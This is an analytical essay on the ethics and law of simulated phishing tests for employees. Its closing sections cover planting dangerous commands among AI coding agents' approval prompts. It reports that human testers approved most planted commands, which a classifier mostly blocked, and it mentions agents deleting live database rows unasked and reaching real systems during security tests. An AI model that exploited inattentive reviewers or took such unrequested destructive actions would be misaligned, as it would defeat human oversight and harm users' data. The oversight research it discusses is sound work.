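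The conflict is less severe than it looks, because staff only need to be unaware of when the test will happen. Athletes agree to drug tests without knowing the dates, and an employee could likewise agree in January to a year of surprise phishing tests.

### How much can staff know before the test stops working?

An employer that doesn't tell staff about the tests gets the most accurate measurement, but probably only the first time. People who click see a training page and tell their colleagues, so much of the workforce has heard about the tests by the second round. Employers still often give no warning. *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* (Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 793 UK residents who used technology at work. Of the 179 who had been through a simulated campaign, 64% said nobody had told them about it in advance.

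General notice means telling staff that tests occur but not when, as UC San Diego Health did. This may make people warier and so lower the failure rate. But if the notice is permanent, staff are equally wary of real phishing, so the test still measures their ordinary vigilance. Even with notice, more than half of UC San Diego Health's employees clicked at least once in eight months, which left plenty of failures to measure. The notice may still have had some effect, but the trial could not detect it without a comparison group of employees who knew nothing about the tests.

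An employer can also announce the period in which a test will come, such as the next two weeks. How much accuracy the test loses should depend on the length of that period. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a blog post from an internet research group in San Diego, observes that people would probably behave differently if they knew someone was studying their internet use for the next hour, and asks whether they would keep up the change for a year.

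None of the trials described so far varied the length of the notice. An employer could vary it by telling randomly chosen groups to expect a test within a week, a quarter or a year, then sending everyone the same email on the same day. CAIDA also questions whether an underestimate of the click rate matters. If 15% of staff click in a month when they expect a test, the employer already knows it has a problem.

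The fullest disclosure is to label the email itself as a test, as in an announced drill. This removes the deception, but a labelled email can't measure how vigilant staff normally are. Laboratory studies can't fully make up for this limitation. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* points out that a laboratory differs from normal work even when participants don't know what the researchers are studying.

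Complete secrecy is hard to defend because it gains the employer little more than one round of results that are less affected by staff expecting a test. But even with notice, employees who can't decline a test haven't consented to it.

To measure how much consent matters, Schwab and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of 16 descriptions of a planned phishing simulation and asked how acceptable it would be at their own company, on a scale from 1 to 10. A simulation with no consent, no fake reward and no consequences for clicking scored about 6.5. Prior consent added 0.9 points. The answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, a sharp disagreement that these averages don't show. The experiment also can't separate the value of being asked for consent from that of knowing about the simulation, because employees who consent to it also learn about it.

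### What researchers have to do

The American Psychological Association's ethics code is one of two sets of American rules that have shaped the debate about phishing experiments. It allows deception only if a study has significant prospective value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

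A separate standard lets psychologists conduct some studies of job or organisational effectiveness without participants' consent. The study must be unlikely to cause distress or harm, must pose no risk to participants' employability, and must protect their confidentiality.

The Common Rule, a regulation shared by many US federal agencies, governs the research on people that those agencies fund. It requires approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the participants. The board can waive consent if:

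- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the harm or discomfort of daily life or a routine examination
- researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate

A later revision added that researchers may use identifiable information under a waiver only if anonymous information would not practicably do.

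A class project at Indiana University in April 2005 tested these conditions. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers collected data on students' friendships from social networking sites and sent students emails that appeared to come from a friend. The emails linked to a site that asked for the student's university password. A control group got the same message from an invented person with a university address. In the first group 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% in the control group.

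The researchers checked the passwords through the university's login system and did not store them. Students who entered a valid password saw a false message saying that the server was overloaded and that they should try again later, which let the researchers count how many kept trying.

The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 921 students, using the names and addresses of another 810 as apparent senders. None of these students had consented. The university's review board had approved this after concluding that it would cause "minimal to no real harm" (quoted in Schechter and Bravo-Lillo, 2014, *Anticipating Experimental Risks Using Surveys*).

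After the experiment, the researchers sent everyone involved an explanation and a link to a blog for anonymous comments. The campus support centre received 30 complaints (1.7% of participants), and seven students asked the researchers to exclude their data. These low numbers may understate how many people minded, because complaining takes effort and victims may have been embarrassed. No one who commented on the blog admitted falling for the email.

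The blog received 440 posts in three days. Jagatic and colleagues say most were supportive, while Schechter and Bravo-Lillo call them mostly negative. The mood may have changed. When the blog had just over 40 comments, Indiana Daily Student's *Students go phishing for user info* (2005) described most of them as furious. Outsiders then arrived from Slashdot, a technology site, and some attacked the students who had complained. The blog is therefore a poor guide to what participants thought.

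The students whom the researchers impersonated suffered some of the clearest harm. Friends wrote to ask about the strange email, and some of the supposed senders concluded that their computers had a virus. They may have needlessly changed passwords and installed antivirus software near the end of the semester. One told the Indiana Daily Student that she felt "kind of used". A review limited to the people who received the emails would have missed this harm.

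A programming error also caused trouble in another part of the project. The researchers meant to forward a message from a group of friends, but the program sent it back to the person who had supposedly written it, and some recipients took this for a virus too. Even when a board has approved a careful design, a software error can change what staff or students receive.

Resnik and Finn (2018) argue in *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* that phishing experiments can be ethical without ordinary informed consent if researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and debrief them afterwards. Students in the Indiana experiment could withdraw only once it was over. People can't opt out beforehand without at least general notice, so completely secret testing would not meet these conditions.

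### Why the same email escapes the rules at work

If Indiana's IT department had sent those emails only to check the university's defences, it would probably not have needed the review board's approval, even though the recipients could have had the same experience. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and an employer measuring how many of its own staff click is not usually doing that. Most private companies also have no federal research funding that would bring them under the rule, and the psychologists' code does not bind an IT department.

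UC San Diego Health designed its randomised trial as part of an effort to improve its own training, and its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the trial. The outside researchers then asked the university's human subjects review board for permission to study the results. According to Ho and colleagues, the board classed the analysis as "non-human subjects research" because the data collection already existed and the data were anonymous.

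The ruling makes sense for the analysis, because researchers who see only that an anonymous employee clicked in March can't do that employee much harm. Ho and colleagues add that staff already faced phishing simulations, so studying the results created no new work or risk for them. But this doesn't show that the centre was right to deceive staff by sending the emails.

Researchers can also influence an exercise without formally conducting it. At the logistics company, Lain and colleagues helped design the experiment and recommended the warnings that employees saw. The company's security chief approved the study, the company sent the emails, and the researchers received anonymised data at the end.

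UC San Diego Health's staff still got some of what the research rules would have required. They had general notice and the centre's assurance that their results would not affect their employment, which is similar to the psychologists' condition about employability. Ho and colleagues don't mention a chance to opt out, and the centre gave no explanation beyond the training page.

Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message, so they may never have learned that they had failed a test. Telling them during the trial would have spoiled the comparison, but the centre could have written to everyone afterwards, as the Swiss company that worked with Lain and colleagues did.

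### Did staff agree when they took the job?

Employers who don't ask for consent could argue that employees already consented by signing the employment contract. This is true only if the contract or a policy it refers to mentions the tests, new employees understand roughly what the tests involve, and they can realistically refuse.

The argument that staff consented when they took the job often fails because they weren't told about the tests. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, fewer than 3% of those who had been through a simulated phishing campaign said they had heard about it during the application process. A contract clause that allows the employer to monitor email or requires security training doesn't warn staff that the IT department may lie to them. Even staff who agree to "phishing exercises" haven't agreed to every lure, such as a false report of a deadly virus on campus.

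The contract may also justify the tests by giving the employer authority to check how people do their work. A shop relies on this authority when it sends mystery shoppers to its tills without asking each cashier's permission. But the employer then has to show that a particular check is reasonable, and the employee's signature isn't evidence of that. Employees also have expectations that aren't written in the contract, which researchers call the psychological contract. Schwab and colleagues say that these include openness about the employer's intentions, and that failing to meet them can weaken people's commitment to security.

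### Would staff have agreed if asked?

A hypothetical agreement could justify the test only if staff would have said yes and if that were a good enough substitute for asking them.

Schechter and Bravo-Lillo examined the first assumption by describing the Indiana experiment, as if it had not yet happened, to 3,539 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The description said that students would learn the truth afterwards and could withdraw their data. Asked whether they would want someone they cared about to take part, 47% said no, 30% said yes and the rest had no preference. But only 31% said that researchers should not be allowed to proceed. At least 16% of respondents therefore didn't want someone they cared about to take part but did not say that the experiment should be forbidden.

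People objected much less to a different deception, in which researchers showed fake security warnings to people doing a paid online task. Only 7% of respondents opposed that experiment, and only one of the 135 who said they had taken part in it opposed it. People may therefore mind a deception less in practice than they expect to. However, those participants had signed a consent form, though it hid the study's purpose, and people who resented the deception may have left the site before the survey.

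These answers show that an employer can't assume people would agree. But the respondents were not employees judging a test by their own employer, so we can't infer from their answers how hospital staff would feel about a fake dress-code email.

The second assumption is even weaker. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted because they can't ask, but an employer can ask its staff whether they agree to surprise tests in general without revealing the date of the next one. Even if most staff would agree, their agreement would not count as consent from the others.

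Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling out a test than for justifying one. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo had approval to email victims of password breaches for a study, but abandoned the plan when survey respondents objected strongly. An employer could similarly show a proposed lure to people in comparable jobs elsewhere and drop it if many of them dislike it.

### Does the benefit justify the deception?

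An employer might concede that nobody consented but argue that the test is justified because it helps prevent attacks. For that argument to hold, the test must do some good, the good must outweigh the burden on staff, the burden must fall fairly, and there must be no available method that works as well with less deception.

This argument is weak if the aim is to teach, because the measured benefits of training pages are small or absent and an employer can explain a scam to everyone without first trying it on them. It is stronger if the aim is to measure vigilance, which an announced drill can't do. But a measurement does good only if someone will act on it. For example, a hospital has a reason to run the test if it will pay for more secure logins when more than 10% of staff click, but it needs some other reason if it has already decided to buy them.

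Ho and colleagues argue that their study could benefit employees whatever it found, since a negative result would be a reason to stop wasting their time on training. That is a good argument for a trial with a control group, but not for an ordinary campaign, which can't show whether the training works.

Fairness depends on who bears the burden and who benefits. Asking hospital staff to put up with an occasional harmless trick to protect patients' records seems reasonable, especially if managers receive the same emails. It is harder to justify singling out one department every month only because its failures help make the case for a bigger security budget.

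### The objection from unequal power

In each of these arguments, the employer is defending how it treats people who depend on it for their income. An employee who refuses to take part may look careless or disloyal, and is in no position to test the chief executive with a fake bonus offer. If people sign whatever they must to keep a job, even explicit consent counts for little.

Employers can reply that they do many unwelcome things on the same unequal terms, such as auditing expense claims, and nobody thinks each employee has to agree. That shows that unequal power doesn't rule out every check on staff. But an expense audit doesn't require deceiving staff, so the comparison doesn't settle whether employers may do that.

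A better reply is to reduce what the employee stands to lose. In the experiment by Schwab and colleagues, the threat of dismissal lowered a campaign's acceptability by 3.4 points and an interview with the employee lowered it by 1.6, while training made no significant difference. By these estimates, a campaign with both consent and the threat of dismissal would score about 4.0, compared with 6.5 for a campaign with neither. People therefore seem to care more about keeping their jobs than about being asked for permission. A promise to protect jobs helps only if staff believe it, which depends partly on what the employer records and who can see those records.

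A union or staff council could also negotiate the rules for a year of tests, inspect the lures and check that managers never see individual results, without telling members the dates. This would meet Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's condition that participants' representatives can verify that there is no risk, though it would not give each employee a veto.

Schwab and colleagues recommend asking each person for consent and offering other training to those who refuse. This respects individuals more, but it makes the failure rate less informative. Attackers will write to everyone, and the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. An employer that needs a figure for its whole workforce could agree on the general rules with staff representatives and still excuse anyone with a reason to opt out, such as a recent experience of fraud.

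### When does debriefing help?

Debriefing comes too late to supply consent, but it can correct false beliefs and let people object. Indiana's supposed senders needed to learn within days, not months later, that they had never had a virus, before they spent more time trying to fix their computers. A debriefing that covered only the people who clicked would have missed them.

Finn and Jakobsson, in *Designing and Conducting Phishing Experiments* (2007), suggested that it may sometimes be kinder not to tell people about a fake attack. In a passage quoted by CAIDA, they argue that the attack shouldn't harm people as long as researchers keep any information secure, whereas learning about it might. They add that the right to know the truth is not recognised as absolute. They say the Common Rule requires further information only "when appropriate", so researchers could in some cases leave it out.

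In Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's experiment, fake messages led recipients to the genuine eBay site. The researchers learned only that someone had logged in, not the password, and they never told the recipients they had been tested.

CAIDA replies that the argument against debriefing defeats itself, because people would be upset to learn that researchers had deceived them, and the proposed remedy is to deceive them completely. Silence also hides evidence of harm. Many of Indiana's students could complain about the experiment only because the researchers had told them about it. If researchers say nothing, a lack of complaints is almost no evidence that people wouldn't have minded. Finn's later article with Resnik made debriefing one of the conditions for an ethical experiment.

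The case for not telling people afterwards that they were tested is strongest when strangers run a single study and the recipient deleted the message without a second thought. It is much weaker at work, where colleagues talk, the tests recur and the employee has to keep trusting the sender. An employer can tell all staff what the fake message was and why the company sent it, without naming anyone who clicked, and can give individual results privately.

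Debriefing can wrong staff further if it shames them in front of a manager or colleagues, or treats them as culprits when the employer lied. With a lure such as a fake day off, even a kind explanation hurts, and the employer can prevent that only by choosing a different lure.

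## What may an employer record about individuals, and what may follow from it?

An employer that debriefs its staff without naming anyone still knows who clicked. Each recipient of a simulated phishing message gets a link with a unique code, which lets the platform attach a name to every click, attempted login and visit to the training page.

Logs of who clicked on a simulated phishing email can reveal employees' personal interests as well as their carelessness. Boehm, Hey and Ortner (2016), in *How to measure IT security awareness of employees*, describe a plan to test staff secretly at a large hospital in northern Germany. They point out that someone who clicks on an email about football, family planning or a disease has also shown an interest in the subject. They recommend neutral lures, such as a webmail administrator's request for a password, where a response reveals only that the person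 has an account with that service.

### From a log to a list of names

Some platforms turn the log into a risk score for each employee. AttackSimulator's vendor guide, *Why Phishing Risk Thresholds Matter in 2026*, recommends using the score to identify patterns, because a single failure may reflect an unusually convincing lure or a rushed day. Many employers simply count failures and attach a consequence to each number. The table compares the steps at a New York foundation (the Research Foundation for SUNY's *Central Office Phishing Exercise Compliance Reward and Non-Compliance Escalation Procedure*, 2024) and a British university (the University of Greenwich's *Our phishing intervention measures*).

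| Failure | Foundation | University |
|---|---|---|
| First | Email from a security officer | Short training |
| Second | Compulsory course; supervisor told | Longer course |
| Third | Another course; discussion with supervisor and security officer | Full course within five working days; line manager told |
| Fourth | Another course; meeting that includes a vice president | IT access removed; meeting with a senior executive and human resources |
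| Later | Further meetings; possible technical restrictions | Possible disciplinary process |

The rules for counting and clearing failures matter as much as the steps that failures trigger. At the foundation, one exercise can count as two failures, so a single email can lead to a compulsory course and a notice to the supervisor, even for someone with a clean record. The count returns to zero six months after a single failure, or a year after the latest of several. If the foundation tested monthly, someone with a 10% chance of clicking each time would have only a 28% chance of going a year without a failure, and could stay on the list for a long time.

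The foundation can remove false positives from a person's count. It also enters employees who pass four times in a row into a prize draw. Doing nothing counts as a pass, so an employee who leaves every email unread also qualifies.

Other employers penalise people for skipping the training rather than for clicking. Under the University of Wisconsin System's *Information Security Awareness* policy, employees who fail a simulation may have to take extra training, and those who don't complete it within 30 days may lose their network account. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette's *UL IT SXXX Phishing Attack Simulation Standards* keep individual responses confidential, limit their use to training and improvement, and provide only for aggregate reports.

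A few employers reportedly dismiss people for repeatedly failing phishing tests. Joshua Crumbaugh, who heads a company that sells non-punitive phishing simulations, said in IT Brew's *How to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (2024) that he knew of several of America's 50 largest companies that fire employees after three failures. He did not name them. John LaCour of PhishLabs, another vendor, told the news site Krebs on Security (2019) that such extreme policies were rare.

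### Does compulsory training help repeat clickers?

The most direct evidence comes from an American healthcare system. *Evaluation of a mandatory phishing training program for high-risk employees* (2019), by Gordon and colleagues, covers 20 simulated campaigns. Of the 5,416 employees who received all 20 emails, 772 clicked on at least five and counted as "offenders" in the study. After the fifteenth campaign, the employer introduced compulsory training for offenders.

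Click rates fell over the 20 campaigns among both offenders and everyone else, but the training had no substantial effect, and offenders remained more likely to click. The study had no comparison group of untrained offenders, so it can't rule out a small benefit. But people selected for a bad run usually do somewhat better afterwards even without training, which should have made the training look more effective than it was.

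Only 975 of the 5,416 employees never clicked, so a policy that counted every click and never reset the count would have put 82% of staff on its list.

The Swiss trial had too few repeat failures to settle the question, and none of the trials described so far tested the threat of dismissal.

### The dispute over consequences

Supporters of penalties regard repeated clicking as an ordinary performance problem. One reader of Krebs on Security compared it to a shop worker repeatedly forgetting to lock up. Another wrote that a former employer had a series of warnings that could end in dismissal, and that people became "pretty cautious" after the written warning. This anecdote is anonymous, but the argument for penalties has some force. One stolen password can expose thousands of patients' records, and a hospital that knows an employee keeps giving theirs away can't reasonably do nothing.

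The comparison with the shop worker is less fair than it sounds. Locking a door is equally easy every night, but phishing emails are designed to fool their readers, and some work much better than others, as at UC San Diego Health. Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues (2022), in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, similarly found that staff at an Italian hospital were much more likely to act on a customised email than on a general one. If employees receive different emails, their failure counts depend partly on which ones they got.

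Critics also argue that punishment encourages people to hide their mistakes. Rohyt Belani, who ran the simulation company Cofense, told Krebs on Security that people often click on a real phish, realise a few seconds later what they have done and report it. If they expected a penalty, he said, they would be less likely to report it and might deny having clicked.

Some policies create this incentive. The foundation in New York and the university in Greenwich both count real incidents as well as simulated ones, so an employee who admits to clicking on a real phish may move a step closer to a meeting with a senior executive. The security team needs that admission quickly so that it can change the employee's password before an attacker uses it.

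We do not know how much reporting is lost this way. Belani and LaCour sold phishing programmes, so they had reason to want employees to like them. None of the studies described so far compared reporting under strict and lenient policies. At the logistics company, few people reported an email they had just fallen for.

An employer can keep its penalties and still reduce the incentive to hide mistakes by not counting clicks that employees report right away. Another Krebs on Security reader described such a policy, with five steps ending in possible dismissal. This seems better than counting every click, though nobody has tested it.

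### What data protection law allows

In the European Union and the UK, an employer needs a lawful basis for keeping these records. Each has a version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists six lawful bases, most of which fit phishing tests badly.

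Consent is usually unsuitable because workers must give it freely, and they are likely to feel they can't refuse their employer. The employment contract rarely justifies the monitoring either, since it must be necessary for the employer to fulfil its own side of the contract. A legal obligation has to come from the law, so a condition in an insurance policy would not be enough.

That usually leaves the employer's legitimate interests, which involve three tests:

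- whether the employer has a legitimate purpose
- whether the processing is necessary for that purpose
- whether the workers' interests, rights and freedoms override it

Protecting computer systems is clearly a legitimate purpose, but necessity is harder to show. An employer can measure how many of its staff click without recording names. It needs names if it wants to train only the people who failed, but the evidence for that training is weak, which weakens the case for keeping them. The third test would be much harder to pass if people who failed were dismissed rather than given a short lesson.

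The ICO also warns that legitimate interests may be the wrong basis if workers would not reasonably expect the monitoring. It accepts covert monitoring, designed to keep workers unaware of it, only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. A completely secret phishing campaign would probably count as covert, and an employer testing its whole workforce doesn't suspect anyone in particular. An employer that has told staff to expect tests, without giving the dates, is in a much better position.

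Before testing starts, the employer may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people monitored. ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* requires one for monitoring emails and messages. The regulator's examples of high-risk processing that requires an assessment also include monitoring that may lead to financial loss, such as performance management.

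The rules also limit how an employer can later use the records. The ICO gives the example of an employer that collects data on office network connections to see how many desks it needs. The employer should not reuse that data to manage performance without a new lawful basis and a fresh assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate. The same reasoning applies to an employer that collected a phishing log to decide who needed training and later wants to use it in annual appraisals.

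Workers can generally ask to see their data, and they should be able to challenge it because automatic link scanners sometimes produce clicks that no employee made. If the employer justifies monitoring by legitimate interests, workers can also object for reasons specific to their situation, though the employer may refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Boehm and colleagues argued that secret phishing tests could be lawful in Germany under certain conditions. The employer should involve employee representatives beforehand, tell staff about the test soon afterwards and make sure the results don't lead to sanctions. The researchers wanted to compare each person's results before and after training, so they could not make the data fully anonymous. They proposed replacing names with codes and giving the key to an independent outsider, such as a data protection authority.

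Their argument, made while the GDPR was still a draft, relied partly on an analogy with German case law that lets a supermarket manager make secret test purchases to see whether cashiers check trolleys for hidden goods. German employers must now take their lawful basis directly from the GDPR, following a ruling by the EU's highest court that activeMind.legal's *Employee data protection* summarises.

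### Germany's works councils and America's thinner protection

German employees also have collective protection. A works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technical equipment that can monitor their behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement. According to the law firm Oppenhoff (2023), this right applies whenever the equipment makes monitoring possible, whatever the employer intends. It would almost certainly cover a phishing platform that logs clicks by name and an approval queue that records each reviewer's decisions.

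The employer must reach this agreement before it puts an AI system capable of monitoring into productive use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense if it needs one to evaluate the system. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee can settle the terms.

These rights have limits. In December 2024, a labour court in Hesse held that a works council has no mandatory right of co-determination over data protection as such, as GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* explains. Buse's *E-mail monitoring* describes a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court in a dispute over forwarded employee data. An employer that bypasses the council has to stop collecting data, but the council can't make it delete what it already has. An employee can sue for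 damages but must prove an actual loss.

In the United States, most private employers can dismiss employees for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, and no federal law is equivalent to the GDPR. Some states add protections, such as New York, which requires private employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. But an American employee's protection against an unfair phishing score often depends on the employer's own policies, such as the foundation's promises to reset the count and consider false positives.

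### Automatic scoring and the EU AI Act

An employer could also use AI to score reviewers, for example with a model that predicts from their decisions and response times who has stopped paying attention. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, or to make decisions on promotion or dismissal. A spreadsheet that divides a reviewer's misses by the number of planted proposals would fall outside the Act, because software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI.

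The Act has exceptions for systems in these categories that pose little risk, but automatic scoring would have trouble qualifying. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's (2026) summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, no exception is available if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. A model that rates named reviewers would be profiling them. The Commission also refuses an exception in one of its worked examples because the system's output affects which assignments self-employed people get in future. A score that determined who got the next reviewing shift would have a similar effect.

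These rules do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system that a private employer already uses by then will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. Data protection law and works councils' rights already apply to such scoring.

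### When catching the fake is the whole job

A full-time reviewer of AI agents is employed solely to stop harmful actions, whereas recognising phishing is incidental to a nurse's job. The employer therefore has a much stronger claim to know how well the reviewer performs. The closest precedent is testing supermarket cashiers, whose duties include checking trolleys. Testing reviewers also intrudes less on private life than simulated phishing does, because approving a fake request to delete a database reveals nothing about someone's health or hobbies.

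However, the reviewer has more to lose. A nurse's click on a simulated phishing email reveals little about how well they do their job, but a reviewer is employed to catch bad actions, so a miss is performance data from the start. A promise to use it only for training may be hard to believe, so the employer should decide before the first test whether the results can affect pay, shifts or dismissal. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who approves commands from their own coding agent, because they were hired to write software and their position is closer to the nurse's.

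An approval queue also produces far more data than a monthly phishing email. It may log thousands of real decisions per reviewer, with the time each one took, and the company has good reason to keep this record for investigating accidents. Ranking reviewers by speed would use the record for a new purpose. Speed would also be a bad measure, since anyone can wait ten seconds and then approve a command they haven't read.

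Reporting only team results, as the university in Louisiana does, protects people much less in a small team. Suppose four reviewers each get one planted proposal and the company announces a miss rate of 25%. A manager with the shift rota may work out who missed theirs. At 0% or 100%, everyone's result is public. Replacing names with codes doesn't help much if decision times can be matched to the rota. If the company can still identify people from its figures, data protection law still applies to those figures.

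Combining results over several months or teams would help keep individuals from being identified. A company with a single team of four should assume that any result it publishes will identify someone. An employer can't ignore a reviewer who keeps approving harmful actions, but its first response need not be disciplinary. It could require a second approval for the most dangerous commands, or check whether the reviewer has too many requests to read. A few planted proposals provide too little evidence to rank individuals.

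The argument about hidden mistakes is even stronger here than for phishing. A reviewer who realises a minute after approving a real deletion that it was a mistake needs to speak up at once, while colleagues may still be able to stop the command or keep the backup from being overwritten. If the company counts real mistakes together with failed tests, that reviewer has a reason to stay quiet.

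## What happened when harmful requests were planted among agents' approval prompts, and how good is the comparison with phishing?

A company's records about its reviewers are useful only if planted proposals can show which reviewers are still reading the proposals they get. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a test of whether they can. The test involved Claude Code, an agent that writes software and, by default at the time, asked the user before running a command or changing a file.

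Anthropic already knew that users rarely refused approval prompts. Its March post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), reported that users approved 93% of them. Its August post with the test results, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate alone can't show whether users were still reading the prompts. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, whereas they have little reason to object to a request to run tests.

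### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

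Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, a miss rate of 86.4%. Anthropic compared them with the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

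| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. This suggests that a human check adds little once the classifier is in place. However, someone who saw only the few requests that a classifier was unsure about might read them more carefully than someone who had to review every request.

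Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

### How far can we trust these numbers?

With over 1,000 testers, the sampling error is fairly small. By a rough calculation, the refusal rate for people like these is between 12% and 16%. It is less clear how similar the testers were to people who approve agents' actions at work.

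The testers had nothing to lose, since the code and data belonged to an artificial project. A developer whose own customers' orders were at risk might have read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. We can't tell which effect was stronger.

The testers' knowledge of software also matters, because someone who rarely uses a command line could read a dangerous command attentively and still not recognise it. Anthropic describes them as "paid testers" and "paid professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) calls them "paid developers". Willison's blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the same title as Anthropic's. Anthropic did not publish the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

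Fatigue probably explains part of the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people when fresh and when tired. Testers who approve everything instantly get through more prompts than those who read each one, so careless people may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear or how many testers saw it late.

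The classifier's score is incomplete without its false alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't give that rate for the study. It mentions that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included at least one blocked action, but doesn't say how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to support making auto mode the default on most of its plans from 14 August, and a low human score made that decision look better. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly. He wants more independent confirmation of another claim in the post, that auto mode defeats malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

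These testers caught so few dangerous commands that the main conclusion would hold even if the measured rate were far too low. If attentive professionals caught three times as many, they would still approve more than half.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

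The study used a planted proposal only to measure vigilance. Each tester saw just one, so the results can't show whether people who miss a dangerous command, and then learn they missed it, read the next one more carefully. The testers had signed up for a study and nobody's job depended on the outcome, so it also wasn't a covert test of staff.

### A game with many more threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The site recorded 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. Players missed about a third of the threats on average, far fewer than Anthropic's testers did.

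This is weak evidence about working reviewers. The players had chosen to play and knew the game was about spotting threats. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas a real reviewer might not see one for months. The time limit also encouraged guessing. Misses became more common towards the end of a game, perhaps because players were tired or rushing to fit in a few more commands.

The game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat, because the players judged them all under the same conditions. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's "clearly dangerous" commands were similar, most of its testers could probably have recognised theirs if they had been looking for it. The two groups may have differed in skill, so this is only a hint that the problem was inattention more than lack of knowledge.

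### Who recommends testing working reviewers?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations routinely insert artificial failures, outputs known to be bad or replays of near misses into the stream of approvals, then measure whether reviewers catch them. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for the Australian government, which paid for it but has not committed to following it.

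Reid and colleagues distinguish between invented cases and cases taken from past activity. The tester knows the right answer to an invented case because it was designed to be wrong. For a past case, someone with enough time and resources has to examine it to establish the right answer. The organisation can then compare that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload, which measures how much the workload reduces their accuracy. A real near miss is also less likely than an invented case to look artificial.

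They also suggest using the results to decide how much work a reviewer can handle. An organisation would set a maximum workload and track the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, along with measures such as approvals per hour and time spent on each. If the workload got too high, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. A missed planted proposal would count as evidence about the workload as well as the reviewer. Phishing programmes, by contrast, usually respond to a failure by training the employee.

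Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, makes a similar proposal after examining incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real computer systems during security tests. Raftari suggests adding prohibited or ambiguous proposals to controlled evaluations and measuring how often reviewers correctly reject them, along with the reviewers' response times and workload. Raftari proposes this as an experiment and does not recommend deceiving staff during an ordinary working day.

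Both recommendations are brief, and neither comes with results. We know of no organisation that has reported planting fake proposals among the approvals its own staff handle. Some may do so privately, as companies have little reason to publicise how often their reviewers miss things. We have nothing comparable to the large phishing trials, so the case for testing reviewers at work depends heavily on comparisons with other jobs.

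### Where the comparison with phishing holds

A nurse reading email and a developer approving commands to fix a website are both trying to get other work done. Nearly everything they see is harmless, so careful checking usually takes time and has no visible benefit. Employees in the Swiss phishing trial who had fallen for several fakes could describe the warning signs but had been busy. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and may have been similarly preoccupied.

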